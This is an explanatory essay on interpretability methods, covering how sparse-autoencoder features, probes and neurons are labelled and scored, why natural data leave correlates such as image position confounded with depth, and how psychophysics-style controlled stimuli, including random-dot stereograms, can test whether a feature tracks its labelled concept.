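# Testing whether a model's internal feature encodes the concept it is labelled with, using methods from psychophysics

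## What it means to say that a feature encodes a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, and the numbers in these lists are the network's activations. Nobody decides in advance what any of them should stand for. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and the activations end up carrying whatever information helped. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that information is, and they often label what they find. For example, they may find a quantity inside an image model that is high for pictures of dogs and low for most other pictures, and label it "dog". People then use the label to explain the model's answers and predict its behaviour on untested inputs, which requires the label to be right.

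### Features, probes and labels

A feature is a single number that a network computes from its input. The simplest candidate for encoding a concept is a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of activations. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for both cars and cats. The next candidate is a direction in activation space, which in practice means a weighted sum of activations. If f(x) is the list of activations for image x, and u is a list of weights of the same length, the feature is f(x)·u. A neuron is the special case with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0. A sum that adds some neurons and subtracts others can respond to cats alone even if no single neuron in it does.

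A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds such directions without being told what to look for. It learns to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector e into a code z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc), and a decoder approximately rebuilds the vector from the code, e ≈ W_dec z + b_pre. The W's are learned tables of weights, the b's are offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function. Training pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry is a feature, and it measures how much of one dictionary direction the activation vector contains. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DINOv2, an image model that learned from unlabelled photographs.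 DINOv2 turns each small patch of an image into 768 numbers, which the SAE rewrites as a code with about 8 nonzero entries out of 32,000.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately using few active features, with no reward for matching human concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that researchers mostly assume this match. Other dictionaries would also fit the same activations, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) raises this as an objection to treating SAE features as the network's own parts.

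To build a linear probe, a researcher first picks a variable and then fits a linear classifier or regression that predicts it from the activations. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) fitted a probe for depth order, meaning which of two objects in a picture, A or B, is closer to the camera. They averaged the activations over the patches covering each object and subtracted one average from the other to get a difference vector d. The probe estimates the probability that A is closer as logistic(w·d + b), where the logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b that best match the known answers, with a penalty on large weights. The weights are a direction, so a fitted probe also yields a feature, labelled with the variable the researcher chose beforehand.

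A feature's label is a short description of its target variable, the property of the input that the feature supposedly responds to. Researchers usually label an SAE feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most and naming what they have in common, a task they now often give to a language model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs as a source of testable hypotheses, and a label is best treated as one such hypothesis.

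### A feature labelled "depth"

Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate an SAE feature in an image model are of a mug at the edge of a table, a dog's nose almost touching the lens, and the front bumper of a parked car. Someone sees that every photograph shows a near object and labels the feature "depth". The target variable is distance from the camera.

Near objects also share other properties. They take up a lot of the picture. They tend to sit low in the frame, because an ordinary level camera shows nearby ground below more distant ground. The photographer usually focused on them, so they are sharp while the background is blurred. Their surfaces show fine texture, such as hairs or the weave of a cloth, that would be invisible at twenty metres. Each of these properties is a correlate of distance, meaning that it usually varies with distance, so it could activate the feature in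 distance's place. Each is also a cue, because a viewer can infer distance from it. A feature that computed only height in the frame could respond most strongly to exactly the same photographs, and would then get the same label.

Fel and colleagues found three main families among the dictionary features that matter most for estimating depth from DINOv2. One responded to converging perspective lines, another to shadows and soft gradients of light, and the third to abrupt changes in texture, though some features were mixed cases. The same dictionary also contains features for position alone, including one that marks whether a patch lies at the bottom of the image. In a set of ordinary street photographs, a feature for "bottom" would be hard to distinguish from one for "near".

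A feature for distance can be told apart from a feature for a depth cue, such as low position in the picture, by testing cases where the cue is misleading. If a lamp hangs close to the camera but at the top of the picture, a feature for distance should respond to it, while a feature for low position should not. For some purposes, it may still be fine to call the second one a depth feature.

### Three claims that one label can make

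"This feature encodes depth" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The readout claim is that distance can be recovered from the activations. A probe that gives accurate answers on new images supports it.

The tracking claim concerns only the labelled feature. It holds if the feature's activation rises and falls with distance and stays the same when size, position, focus or texture changes but distance does not.

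The use claim is that the model relies on the feature when judging distance. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the activation directly and observing the effect on later processing or the output.

Readout is the easiest to establish, and it implies neither of the others. In the experiments by Zou and Marttinen, the correct depth order could be read from the activations even on pictures where the model gave the wrong answer suggested by size or vertical position, so something else influenced the answer more. Hu and colleagues collect similar cases from brains and language models. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. In language models, the accuracy of a probe for a linguistic property does not necessarily track how much that property matters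 to the model's behaviour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) state in *Use and usability* that linear decoding can show that information is in a form the system could use, but not that the system uses it.

Showing that a variable can be read out from a layer also does not show that a particular feature tracks it, for two reasons. First, distance may be readable from the layer as a whole while the feature labelled "depth" follows height in the frame. Second, the probe may rely on a correlate of distance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) raises this second possibility for probes in general. For this reason, Zou and Marttinen fitted their probe for computer-rendered scenes on a decorrelated set, in which the chosen cues carry no information about the target variable. In their set, the closer object was equally likely to look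 smaller or larger, and equally likely to be higher or lower in the frame.

A model can also use a feature that does not track the concept in its label, and this case is easier to miss. Suppose the "depth" feature really tracks low position, and the model judges distance by low position. Turning the feature up for one object will make the model more likely to call that object closer. This result seems to confirm the label, even though the label is wrong. Hu and colleagues draw a general distinction between causal relevance, which this kind of intervention establishes, and causal role, which is what the component computes. Several accounts of the role can fit the same intervention effect, so an intervention cannot replace a test of tracking.

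### Why natural data leave the tracking claim open

The obvious remedy is to look at more photographs. A little algebra shows why that helps less than one would hope. Let n be how near an object is and l how low it sits in the frame, and suppose the feature's response is

r = a·n + b·l.

The tracking claim says that b is zero. Now suppose that in ordinary photographs lowness goes along with nearness, l = c·n + e, where e is whatever part of lowness has nothing to do with distance. Substituting gives

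r = (a + b·c)·n + b·e.

If e is always zero, we can estimate only the sum a + b·c from the data. A pure distance feature, with a = 1 and b = 0, and a pure position feature, with a = 0 and b = 1/c, then give identical responses to every photograph in the collection. Adding more photographs from the same source would not help us tell them apart.

In practice e is not always zero. Even in the photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower of two objects was the nearer one only about three times in four. Only the exceptions provide evidence about b, and looking at the images that activate the feature most strongly is a poor way to find them. If several cues increase the activation, they will agree in most of those images. A regression over the whole collection works better, but it has to separate the effects of size, position, focus and texture at once, and it has to assume the right shape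 for the response. If the response is curved, a wrong assumption about its shape can be mistaken for an effect of a correlate.

Brain recordings can support more than one label for the same area. In *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015) used fMRI to record brain activity while four people viewed 1,386 natural photographs. To find out what three scene-responsive areas represent, they fitted three regression models to the responses. One used the amount of fine and coarse pattern at each orientation, one used human ratings of how far away the main content was, and one used the kinds of object present. All three models predicted the responses, but most of the variance they explained was shared, and very little was unique to any one model. The study concluded that there was no good basis for preferring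 any of the three, so "distance" would have been as defensible a label for those areas as either of the others.

Joshi and colleagues state that, for language models, testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires settings in which one changes and the other does not. Natural text may offer few such settings.

Natural images are still useful for finding a candidate label, but deciding between that label and its rivals takes images for which the labels predict different responses. Victor (2026) argues in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* that natural images are a shortcut to the small set of possible images that a narrowly tuned neuron responds to, while artificial stimuli allow more stringent tests of a model of what the neuron does. Lescroart and colleagues chose natural photographs because, in a nonlinear system, results from a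 narrow, hand-picked range of stimuli may not hold outside that range.

### Psychophysics and its two uses in interpretability

Psychophysics measures how controlled changes in a stimulus change a response. It began in the nineteenth century with the study of human perception. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a dark room, looks at grey lines or dots on a screen, and responds on seeing a particular one (He, Achterberg et al., 2024). The stimuli are deliberately simple so that a change in the response can have only one cause. The same logic applies to a network, with a feature's activation in place of the person's response.

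Three tools from psychophysics can help test a feature's label. A cue conflict is a stimulus in which two cues, or a cue and the target variable, indicate different answers, such as a near lamp placed high in the frame, where height usually suggests distance. A tuning curve plots the feature's response as one property varies in steps, such as an object's distance from one metre to ten, with its size and position in the picture held fixed. A threshold is the stimulus strength or difference at which a response reaches a fixed criterion, such as 75% correct. Researchers read it from a psychometric function, which plots response probability against stimulus strength.

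Interpretability papers use the word "psychophysics" for two kinds of experiment, one of which treats the network as the experimental subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave language models sentences containing numbers, durations and lengths, and measured how far apart the resulting activations lay. The spacing was closer to logarithmic than to linear in every layer of the main analysis, much as people's ability to tell magnitudes apart depends on their ratio. Yet this is another case in which information can be read from the activations without the model using it. The two main models performed at chance when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater. In the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, pushing the activations along the magnitude direction changed number comparisons hardly more than pushing them in random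 directions did.

In the other kind of experiment, human subjects judge how understandable a feature is. In the standard task, a participant sees images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports more than 130,000 such responses, from over 1,900 participants, on 767 units in nine models. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with an automatic measure of image similarity. Their method, which they called "in-silico psychophysics", still estimates what people would judge.

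People can sometimes choose correctly in this task without knowing what the unit encodes. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, apparently by working out what the unit was not about. The researchers therefore asked people to click on the place in a new image where an SAE feature would fire, or to describe the feature in their own words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants on six image models. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but scored lowest at locating them.

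Tests on people measure whether a person can form a workable idea of a feature from its example images. They do not establish the tracking claim, because the new images are also natural, and the nearest object in a natural photograph is usually low in the frame. A participant who takes the mug, the dog's nose and the bumper to mean "near things" will click on the nearest object in the next photograph, and the click will usually score well even if the feature follows only low position.

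## How features are labelled and how the labels are scored

Language models now write most feature labels, because there are too many features for people to describe. An SAE for a language model typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), while studies that inspect features by hand tend to cover about a hundred. Another language model then usually grades the labels. How far a good grade supports the tracking claim depends on which inputs the grader is given and what the score measures, and both vary a lot between studies.

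### From activating inputs to a one-sentence label

In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, an early automatic labelling method. They collected images with concepts marked pixel by pixel, and gave each neuron the concept whose marked regions best overlapped with the places where the neuron was active. A neuron could only get a label from their list of concepts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues removed this restriction. They showed GPT-4 text excerpts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, was active, and asked for a description. A language model then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. Current practice still consists of these two steps.

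*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example of how researchers now label features and score the labels. It records where each feature fires in articles totalling about 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each feature, it selects up to ten excerpts with the strongest activations, plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Each excerpt contains the token of interest and up to 32 tokens before it. One language model reads the excerpts and writes a one-sentence label. Another language model then reads the label and a new set of excerpts from different articles, and answers yes or no to whether each excerpt fits the label. The new set has up to 50 excerpts on which the feature fires and 50 on which it does not. The label's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen excerpt on which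 the feature fires gets a stronger "yes" than a randomly chosen one on which it does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

This protocol improves on the older recipe by sampling across activation quartiles, since a description that fits the ten strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. It also adds harder negatives, which are excerpts where the feature does not fire but a feature with a similar dictionary direction does. A label such as "legal language" easily separates a contract from a random news story, but with harder negatives it may also have to separate contracts from court rulings. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* also uses closely similar negative sentences, because it found that automatic labels tend to be too broad.

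*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same method to visual neurons in monkeys. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro is given captions of the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, and is asked what distinguishes the two sets. It sees only the captions, not the images. Working from text suits a language model, but the label cannot include a property that the captions leave out, such as how high an object sits in the frame.

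*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels features without using example inputs. The method inserts a feature's dictionary direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature. The trained model can then describe features that were not in its training data, but each description is still a hypothesis about what activates the feature.

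When the right label is unknown, one can check whether several language models agree on one. Kim and colleagues built an inspection tool around this idea, using three models to write labels and three different scores, and tried it with three experts on 16,384 features. They warn that agreement may reflect biases the models share. This is a serious limitation when a label names only a correlate of the concept, since three models that read the same excerpts will probably notice the same conspicuous property. They also use the tool to look for incoherent splitting, their term for a fault that scoring features one at a time cannot reveal. For example, two features may divide mathematical vocabulary arbitrarily between them, yet each looks coherent on its own and "mathematical terms" seems a good label for both.

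### Scoring a label by prediction

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes the three main tasks that graders use to score labels. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, the model reads an excerpt and decides whether any token fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens fit. Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active excerpts the model accepts and the share of inactive excerpts it rejects.

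Chen tested how well one could score without reading the label, using fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels and examples for SAE features. In an active excerpt, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the excerpt's maximum, an average of 1.9 tokens. An inactive excerpt has no such tokens, so the software marks tokens at random. It bases how many it marks on a count of all the tokens in the active excerpts that had any activation, however weak, and marks 3.6 on average. The number of marks therefore indicates whether an excerpt is active. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

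That rule required knowing in advance how many marks the inactive excerpts carried. A version that didn't require this still scored 0.902 against 0.844 on 500 new features. Simulation has a similar leak. Neuronpedia cuts its stored excerpts around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of them peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. Always predicting a peak there, without using the label, gives an average correlation of 0.732.

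These problems do not make the labels worthless. When Chen cut excerpts at random positions instead, one commercial scoring model's scores had a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The language models Chen checked did not seem to be using the mark count, and Chen found no sign that the leaks changed how the features ranked. But an absolute score on such items is weak evidence about a label, and Chen recommends reporting the best label-free score beside it.

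Shuffled labels also help test whether a label is specific to its feature. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied automatic labelling to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. One label describing how the robot carried an object had an AUC of 0.97. Labels belonging to other features scored 0.92 on the same clips, because many features on that task had to do with carrying. The label was therefore accurate but did little to distinguish this feature from the others. Real labels scored higher than shuffled ones in 11 of 12 combinations of feature and task, by 0.17 on average.

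The SAE also needs a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some components stayed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. Even for an arbitrary direction in activation space, the inputs that activate it most strongly often share something a language model can name. An SAE can therefore get a good average score even if it has learned few of the model's own concepts.

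### What different scores measure

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all these evaluations have the same mathematical form. For a set of inputs, the activation vector a lists the feature's activation on each input, and the concept vector c lists whether the label applies to each input, or the probability that it does. The entries of c can come from human raters, an annotated dataset or another model. The score is a function of a and c. The paper compared 18 such functions, drawn from 19 earlier studies and from standard statistics.

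Many of the functions first reduce both vectors to yes or no. Write A for "the feature is strongly active", for instance in the top 5% of its activations, and C for "the label applies". Two conditional probabilities then matter most:

- P(C given A) is the share of strongly activating inputs to which the label applies. Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall.
- P(A given C) is the share of inputs covered by the label that strongly activate the feature. They call this precision.

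The names follow from treating the label as a prediction of the activation. Some papers treat the feature as a detector for the concept instead and swap the names, so it is safer to rely on the probabilities than on the names.

Their example is a feature that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature is active on the first three, so its yes-or-no activation vector A is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Each label has a concept vector C, which is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures where both A and C are 1, divided by the number where at least one of them is 1.

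| Label | P(C given A) | P(A given C) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

P(C given A) is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", so it can't show that a label is too general. Labels that are too specific go undetected with P(A given C), which is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only IoU scores "pet" above the other labels. The most familiar way to check a label is to look at the top images and ask whether the label fits them, which estimates only P(C given A).

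The researchers turned this example into two tests that any scoring function should pass. Both start from a feature and its correct concept vector, c. The missing-labels test deletes half of the 1s in c at random to imitate a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until there are twice as many, to imitate a label that is too general. The score should fall in both tests, and a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as a fall. The percentages below are the share of real features whose score fell, averaged over vision and language models. To pass, a function had to exceed 90% on both tests, for real features and for idealised ones that matched their concept perfectly.

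| Score | What it measures | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | P(C given A) | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | P(A given C) | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| F1-score | harmonic mean of P(C given A) and P(A given C) | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | P(A and C) divided by P(A or C) | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Accuracy | P(A and C both hold, or neither does) | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
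| Balanced accuracy | mean of P(C given A) and P(not C given not A) | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | mean of P(A given C) and P(not A given not C) | 64.2% | 99.5% | no |
| AUC | probability that c is higher on an active input than on an inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Inverse AUC | probability that a is higher where C holds than where it does not | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of a and c | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
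| Correlation, top-and-random | the same, with half the inputs taken from the strongest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Spearman correlation | correlation of the ranks of a and c | 64.1% | 49.2% | no |
| Spearman, top-and-random | the same, with half the inputs taken from the strongest activations | 80.0% | 59.8% | no |
| Cosine similarity | a·c divided by the lengths of both vectors | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
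| WPMI | how much more probable the concept is given A than overall, on a log scale | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Mean activation difference | mean of a given C minus mean of a given not C | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of P(A given c ≥ t) against P(c ≥ t given A), as t varies | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | area under the curve of P(C given a ≥ t) against P(a ≥ t given C), as t varies | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |

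Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 100 inputs out of 100,000, and the correct label covers exactly those. A label that is too general also covers 100 others. P(A given C) and IoU both drop from 1 to 0.5. But AUC and balanced accuracy drop only to 0.9995, because the extra 100 inputs are a tiny part of the 99,900 on which the feature doesn't fire. SAE features are designed to fire rarely, and the prediction tasks above report AUC and balanced accuracy. Harder negatives help because they raise the share of non-firing inputs to which an overly general label applies.

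Plain correlation passes only on a representative sample. Bills and colleagues, and several SAE studies after them, saved effort by taking half of the inputs from the strongest activations and the rest at random. With this sampling, correlation comes close to P(C given A) and fails the extra-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on features whose function they knew, such as the neurons in an image classifier's last layer, checking how consistently each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. Correlation came first, at 0.88 out of 1, but fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

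The five passing scores still offer little protection against a correlate. Oikarinen and colleagues classify spurious correlations as labels that are too general: the strongest inputs all show the concept, but other inputs with the concept leave the feature silent. Their test adds the extra labels at random, though, and a correlate is anything but random. Go back to the feature labelled "depth", and suppose it responds only to objects low in the frame. Among 10,000 image patches, let 400 show something low and 400 something near, with 380 showing both. The feature fires on the 400 low ones. For the label "near":

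P(C given A) = 380/400 = 0.95
P(A given C) = 380/400 = 0.95
IoU = 380/420 ≈ 0.90

With activations of 0 and 1, the F1-score, correlation and cosine similarity are also about 0.95, and AUPRC is 0.90. The label "low in the frame" would score 1, but someone has to propose it first. Even then, errors in a few percent of the concept vector's entries could hide the difference. If half the patches showed something near, and those patches were no more likely than the others to be low in the frame, the correlation for "near" would be zero. The problem therefore comes from the inputs, and a better formula will not fix it.

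### Features that stay silent on matching inputs

P(A given C) is the harder of the two probabilities to estimate, because it requires inputs that the label covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to it without using a label, because when a feature does not activate on texts that fit its label, the cause could be either the label or the feature.

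For each feature, the researchers collected 15 activating excerpts: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a bias towards stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini read the excerpts and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. Feature sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which the feature fires. In early trials, the researchers also gave the writing model the feature's automatic label, and the feature fired less often. They attributed this to the labels being too general and imprecise.

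The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 met the conditions for testing, and 1,347 of those had labels that scored at least 0.9 in automatic grading. Yet 82 of the 1,347 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the texts modelled on their own examples. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Across all the tested features, sensitivity and label score correlated only weakly, at 0.24.

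Bad writing by the model is unlikely to explain most of the failures. To check whether the generated texts fit the examples, the researchers showed human raters a feature's activating excerpts together with one further text, without saying where it came from. Sixty-two of these texts were generated ones that had failed to activate a well-scored feature. Raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. The check was small, and one of the researchers helped with the rating.

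Average sensitivity fell with SAE size, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven types of SAE in a second collection. Feature absorption probably contributes to this decline. Training favours keeping few features active, so a general "mathematics" feature may stay off when a more specific "algebra" feature is already on, and a larger dictionary has room for more of these specific features. However, the averages cover only common features that a short excerpt can activate. That condition excluded about half of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest ones.

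A feature can have high sensitivity and still encode only a correlate of the labelled concept, because texts or pictures made to resemble the examples will also share whatever accompanies the concept in them. An image generator that imitates the mug, the dog's nose and the bumper, which are all low in the frame, will probably put the next object low in the frame too.

### What people can predict

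Experiments with people avoid the concern that one language model is being used to score another's output. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found that when a unit was explained with natural images, people picked the right one of two new images about 80% of the time for all nine networks. No newer network beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. But the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range, and performance fell sharply with images whose activations were less extreme. The 80% result shows that people can tell a unit's strongest inputs from its weakest, which is much easier than predicting its response to an arbitrary photograph.

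Colin and colleagues showed that accounting for above-chance guessing in this task can reverse a comparison between networks. Participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. With uninformative examples, they scored 60.0% and 53.6%. Relative to these baselines, the improvement was larger for ViT-B/32, at roughly 27 points, than for ResNet-50, at 23.

They call performance on their clicking task localizability and performance on their description task semanticity. In both, participants first see an artificial image that strongly activates a feature and nine natural ones, with heatmaps of where it fires. For a click on a new image, let p be the share of the image's pixels whose heatmap values are no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the corresponding share for the image's mean value. The score is

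s = 0.5·p/m if p is below m
s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small area or across the whole picture. If m is 0.7 and the click lands at p = 0.85, the score is 0.75.

The six networks were all vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. On a scale where 50 is chance, the larger supervised model scored 86 for localizability. DINOv3, CLIP and the smaller supervised model all scored close to 80, and DINOv2 and SigLIP scored near 71. Scores for descriptions showed a broadly similar pattern. The concentration of a feature's activity in a small region predicted interpretability and had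 a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, although six networks provide few data points. How well a network classified images did not predict how interpretable its features were.

Experiments with people favour SAE features over single neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 481 people on two older image networks. Participants recognised a common pattern more reliably in the top-activating images of learned dictionary features than in those of single neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

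The clicking task can fail to rule out a correlate, as the mug example showed. The feature also mattered to the network's classification of every new image, so participants never have to decide that it is absent. The description task is no stricter. It scores descriptions on plausibility and on agreement between participants. Plausibility is the similarity between a participant's words and crops from the nine top images, as measured by CLIP, which can compare text with pictures. This score is similar to P(C given A). If the top images of a low-position feature all show something close to the camera, participants will agree on "close-up objects", and those words will fit the crops. The feature will then be consistent and predictable to people even though its label is wrong.

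Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, propose replacing human judges with perceptual similarity models such as DreamSim and LPIPS, which are networks trained to imitate human judgements of how alike two images look. Their odd-one-out task measures how perceptually consistent a feature's strongest inputs are. A second version, cross-odd-one-out, estimates how many distinct concepts a set of features covers. The method needs no verbal descriptions, so it can handle visual patterns that have no name and extends to other kinds of data. For the same reason, it does not test the label, and a feature whose top images look alike scores well whether it is labelled "near" or "low".

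### Writing inputs that could prove a label wrong

Since 2025, several groups have built agents that write their own inputs to test a label. An agent is a language model that can run experiments, look at the results and decide what to try next. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four labels for a feature based on the ten excerpts that activate it most strongly. It then writes a text that should activate the feature if a given label is right, gets the actual activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the label.

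One feature had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the agent found that it responded to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't". Another had a label about land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals. The agent found that it responded to the word "terrestrial" itself and to fragments such as "restrial". The label described a correlate of what the feature responded to, since texts that contain that word are usually about land habitats. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) investigates a similar problem with "reasoning" features that respond to single words.

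The study scored labels by how well they predicted activations on held-out text and by how reliably new texts written from them activated the feature. In one late layer of the language model Qwen3-4b, Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.65 on prediction but only 0.09 on generation, while SAGE's scored 0.67 and 0.28. The study tested only ten features per layer, and SAGE should do well on generation because it revises its labels by writing test texts. Still, the gap between Neuronpedia's two scores is hard to dismiss. A label can predict activations on existing text passably well even when almost no text written from it activates the feature.

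Testing a label only on texts that should activate the feature cannot show whether the label is too narrow or whether the feature also fires on neighbouring subjects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, therefore have a language model write two sets of prompts, one that the label covers and one just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the first set on which the feature fires and the share of the second on which it does not, so a label has to do well on both. Their agent averaged 91.4% on 100 features, against 78.3% for SAGE.

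Liu and colleagues also turned features up and recorded which words became more likely in the model's output. Some features had reliable descriptions of both the words that activated them and the words they promoted. For 70.7% of these features, the two sets of words differed in meaning. In their example, cat-related words activate a feature that makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Even a label that correctly describes what activates a feature may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

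Both agents rely on a language model to produce the right counterexample. This often works for words, because the alternatives to "terrestrial habitats" are fairly easy to list and type, but it is harder for images.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test labels for neurons in image classifiers by giving each label to a text-to-image generator and measuring how often the resulting pictures activate the neuron. The images that activated one neuron most strongly suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and could not show which label was better. Pictures generated from the first label activated the neuron 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second. For ResNet-50, labels from this method had an average activation rate of about 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier methods.

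A high rate shows that P(A given C) is high, at least for generated pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests of this kind favour labels that are too specific. The neuron may also respond to other coats or to woolly rugs, which pictures of curly coats would not reveal. They suggest combining generated inputs with an estimate of P(C given A) from natural data. A generator asked for a curly dense coat will also often draw a dog wearing it, so the 0.98 could reflect a response to certain breeds of dog as much as to their fur.

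To tell whether a feature responds to a concept or to something that usually appears with it, one has to show the concept without that correlate. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent can edit a picture, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and measure how a model's output changes. To check a conclusion, it generates pictures that all contain the target object, some with the suspected correlate and some without. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The researchers also built 130 test models with known dependencies to measure how often the agent was right.

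These experiments looked at the models' outputs, but the same comparison would work on a single feature's activation. A "teacher" feature should respond to a teacher on a beach. A similar test for a "depth" feature could show the same lamp at the same distance and the same size in the picture, once high in the frame and once low. A text prompt can't control distance in metres or size and position in pixels, and an image generator trained on ordinary photographs will tend to place objects where they usually appear.

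## How neuroscientists tested depth cells and face cells

Neuroscientists faced the same labelling problem in the 1960s, when they found brain cells whose firing seemed to signal depth. They had to work out whether depth itself drove the firing. A stimulus that Béla Julesz introduced in 1960 helped, because it shows depth with nearly every other cue removed.

### Depth from dots alone

A person's two eyes see the world from slightly different positions. When both eyes point at a cup, its image falls at the centre of each retina, but the image of a spoon in front of the cup falls at a different horizontal position in each eye. This difference is called binocular disparity, and its sign depends on whether the object is nearer or farther than the point the eyes are aimed at.

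A random-dot stereogram is a pair of pictures, one for each eye. Both contain the same random black and white dots, except that in one picture a central patch is shifted sideways by a few dots and the gap is filled with new random dots. Each picture alone is noise, with no outlines, shading or perspective, and nothing in it looks bigger or lower than anything else. Yet someone who sees one picture with each eye sees the patch float in front of the background or behind it. *Neural architectures for stereo vision* explains that Julesz's work drew attention to this ability of stereo vision to break camouflage.

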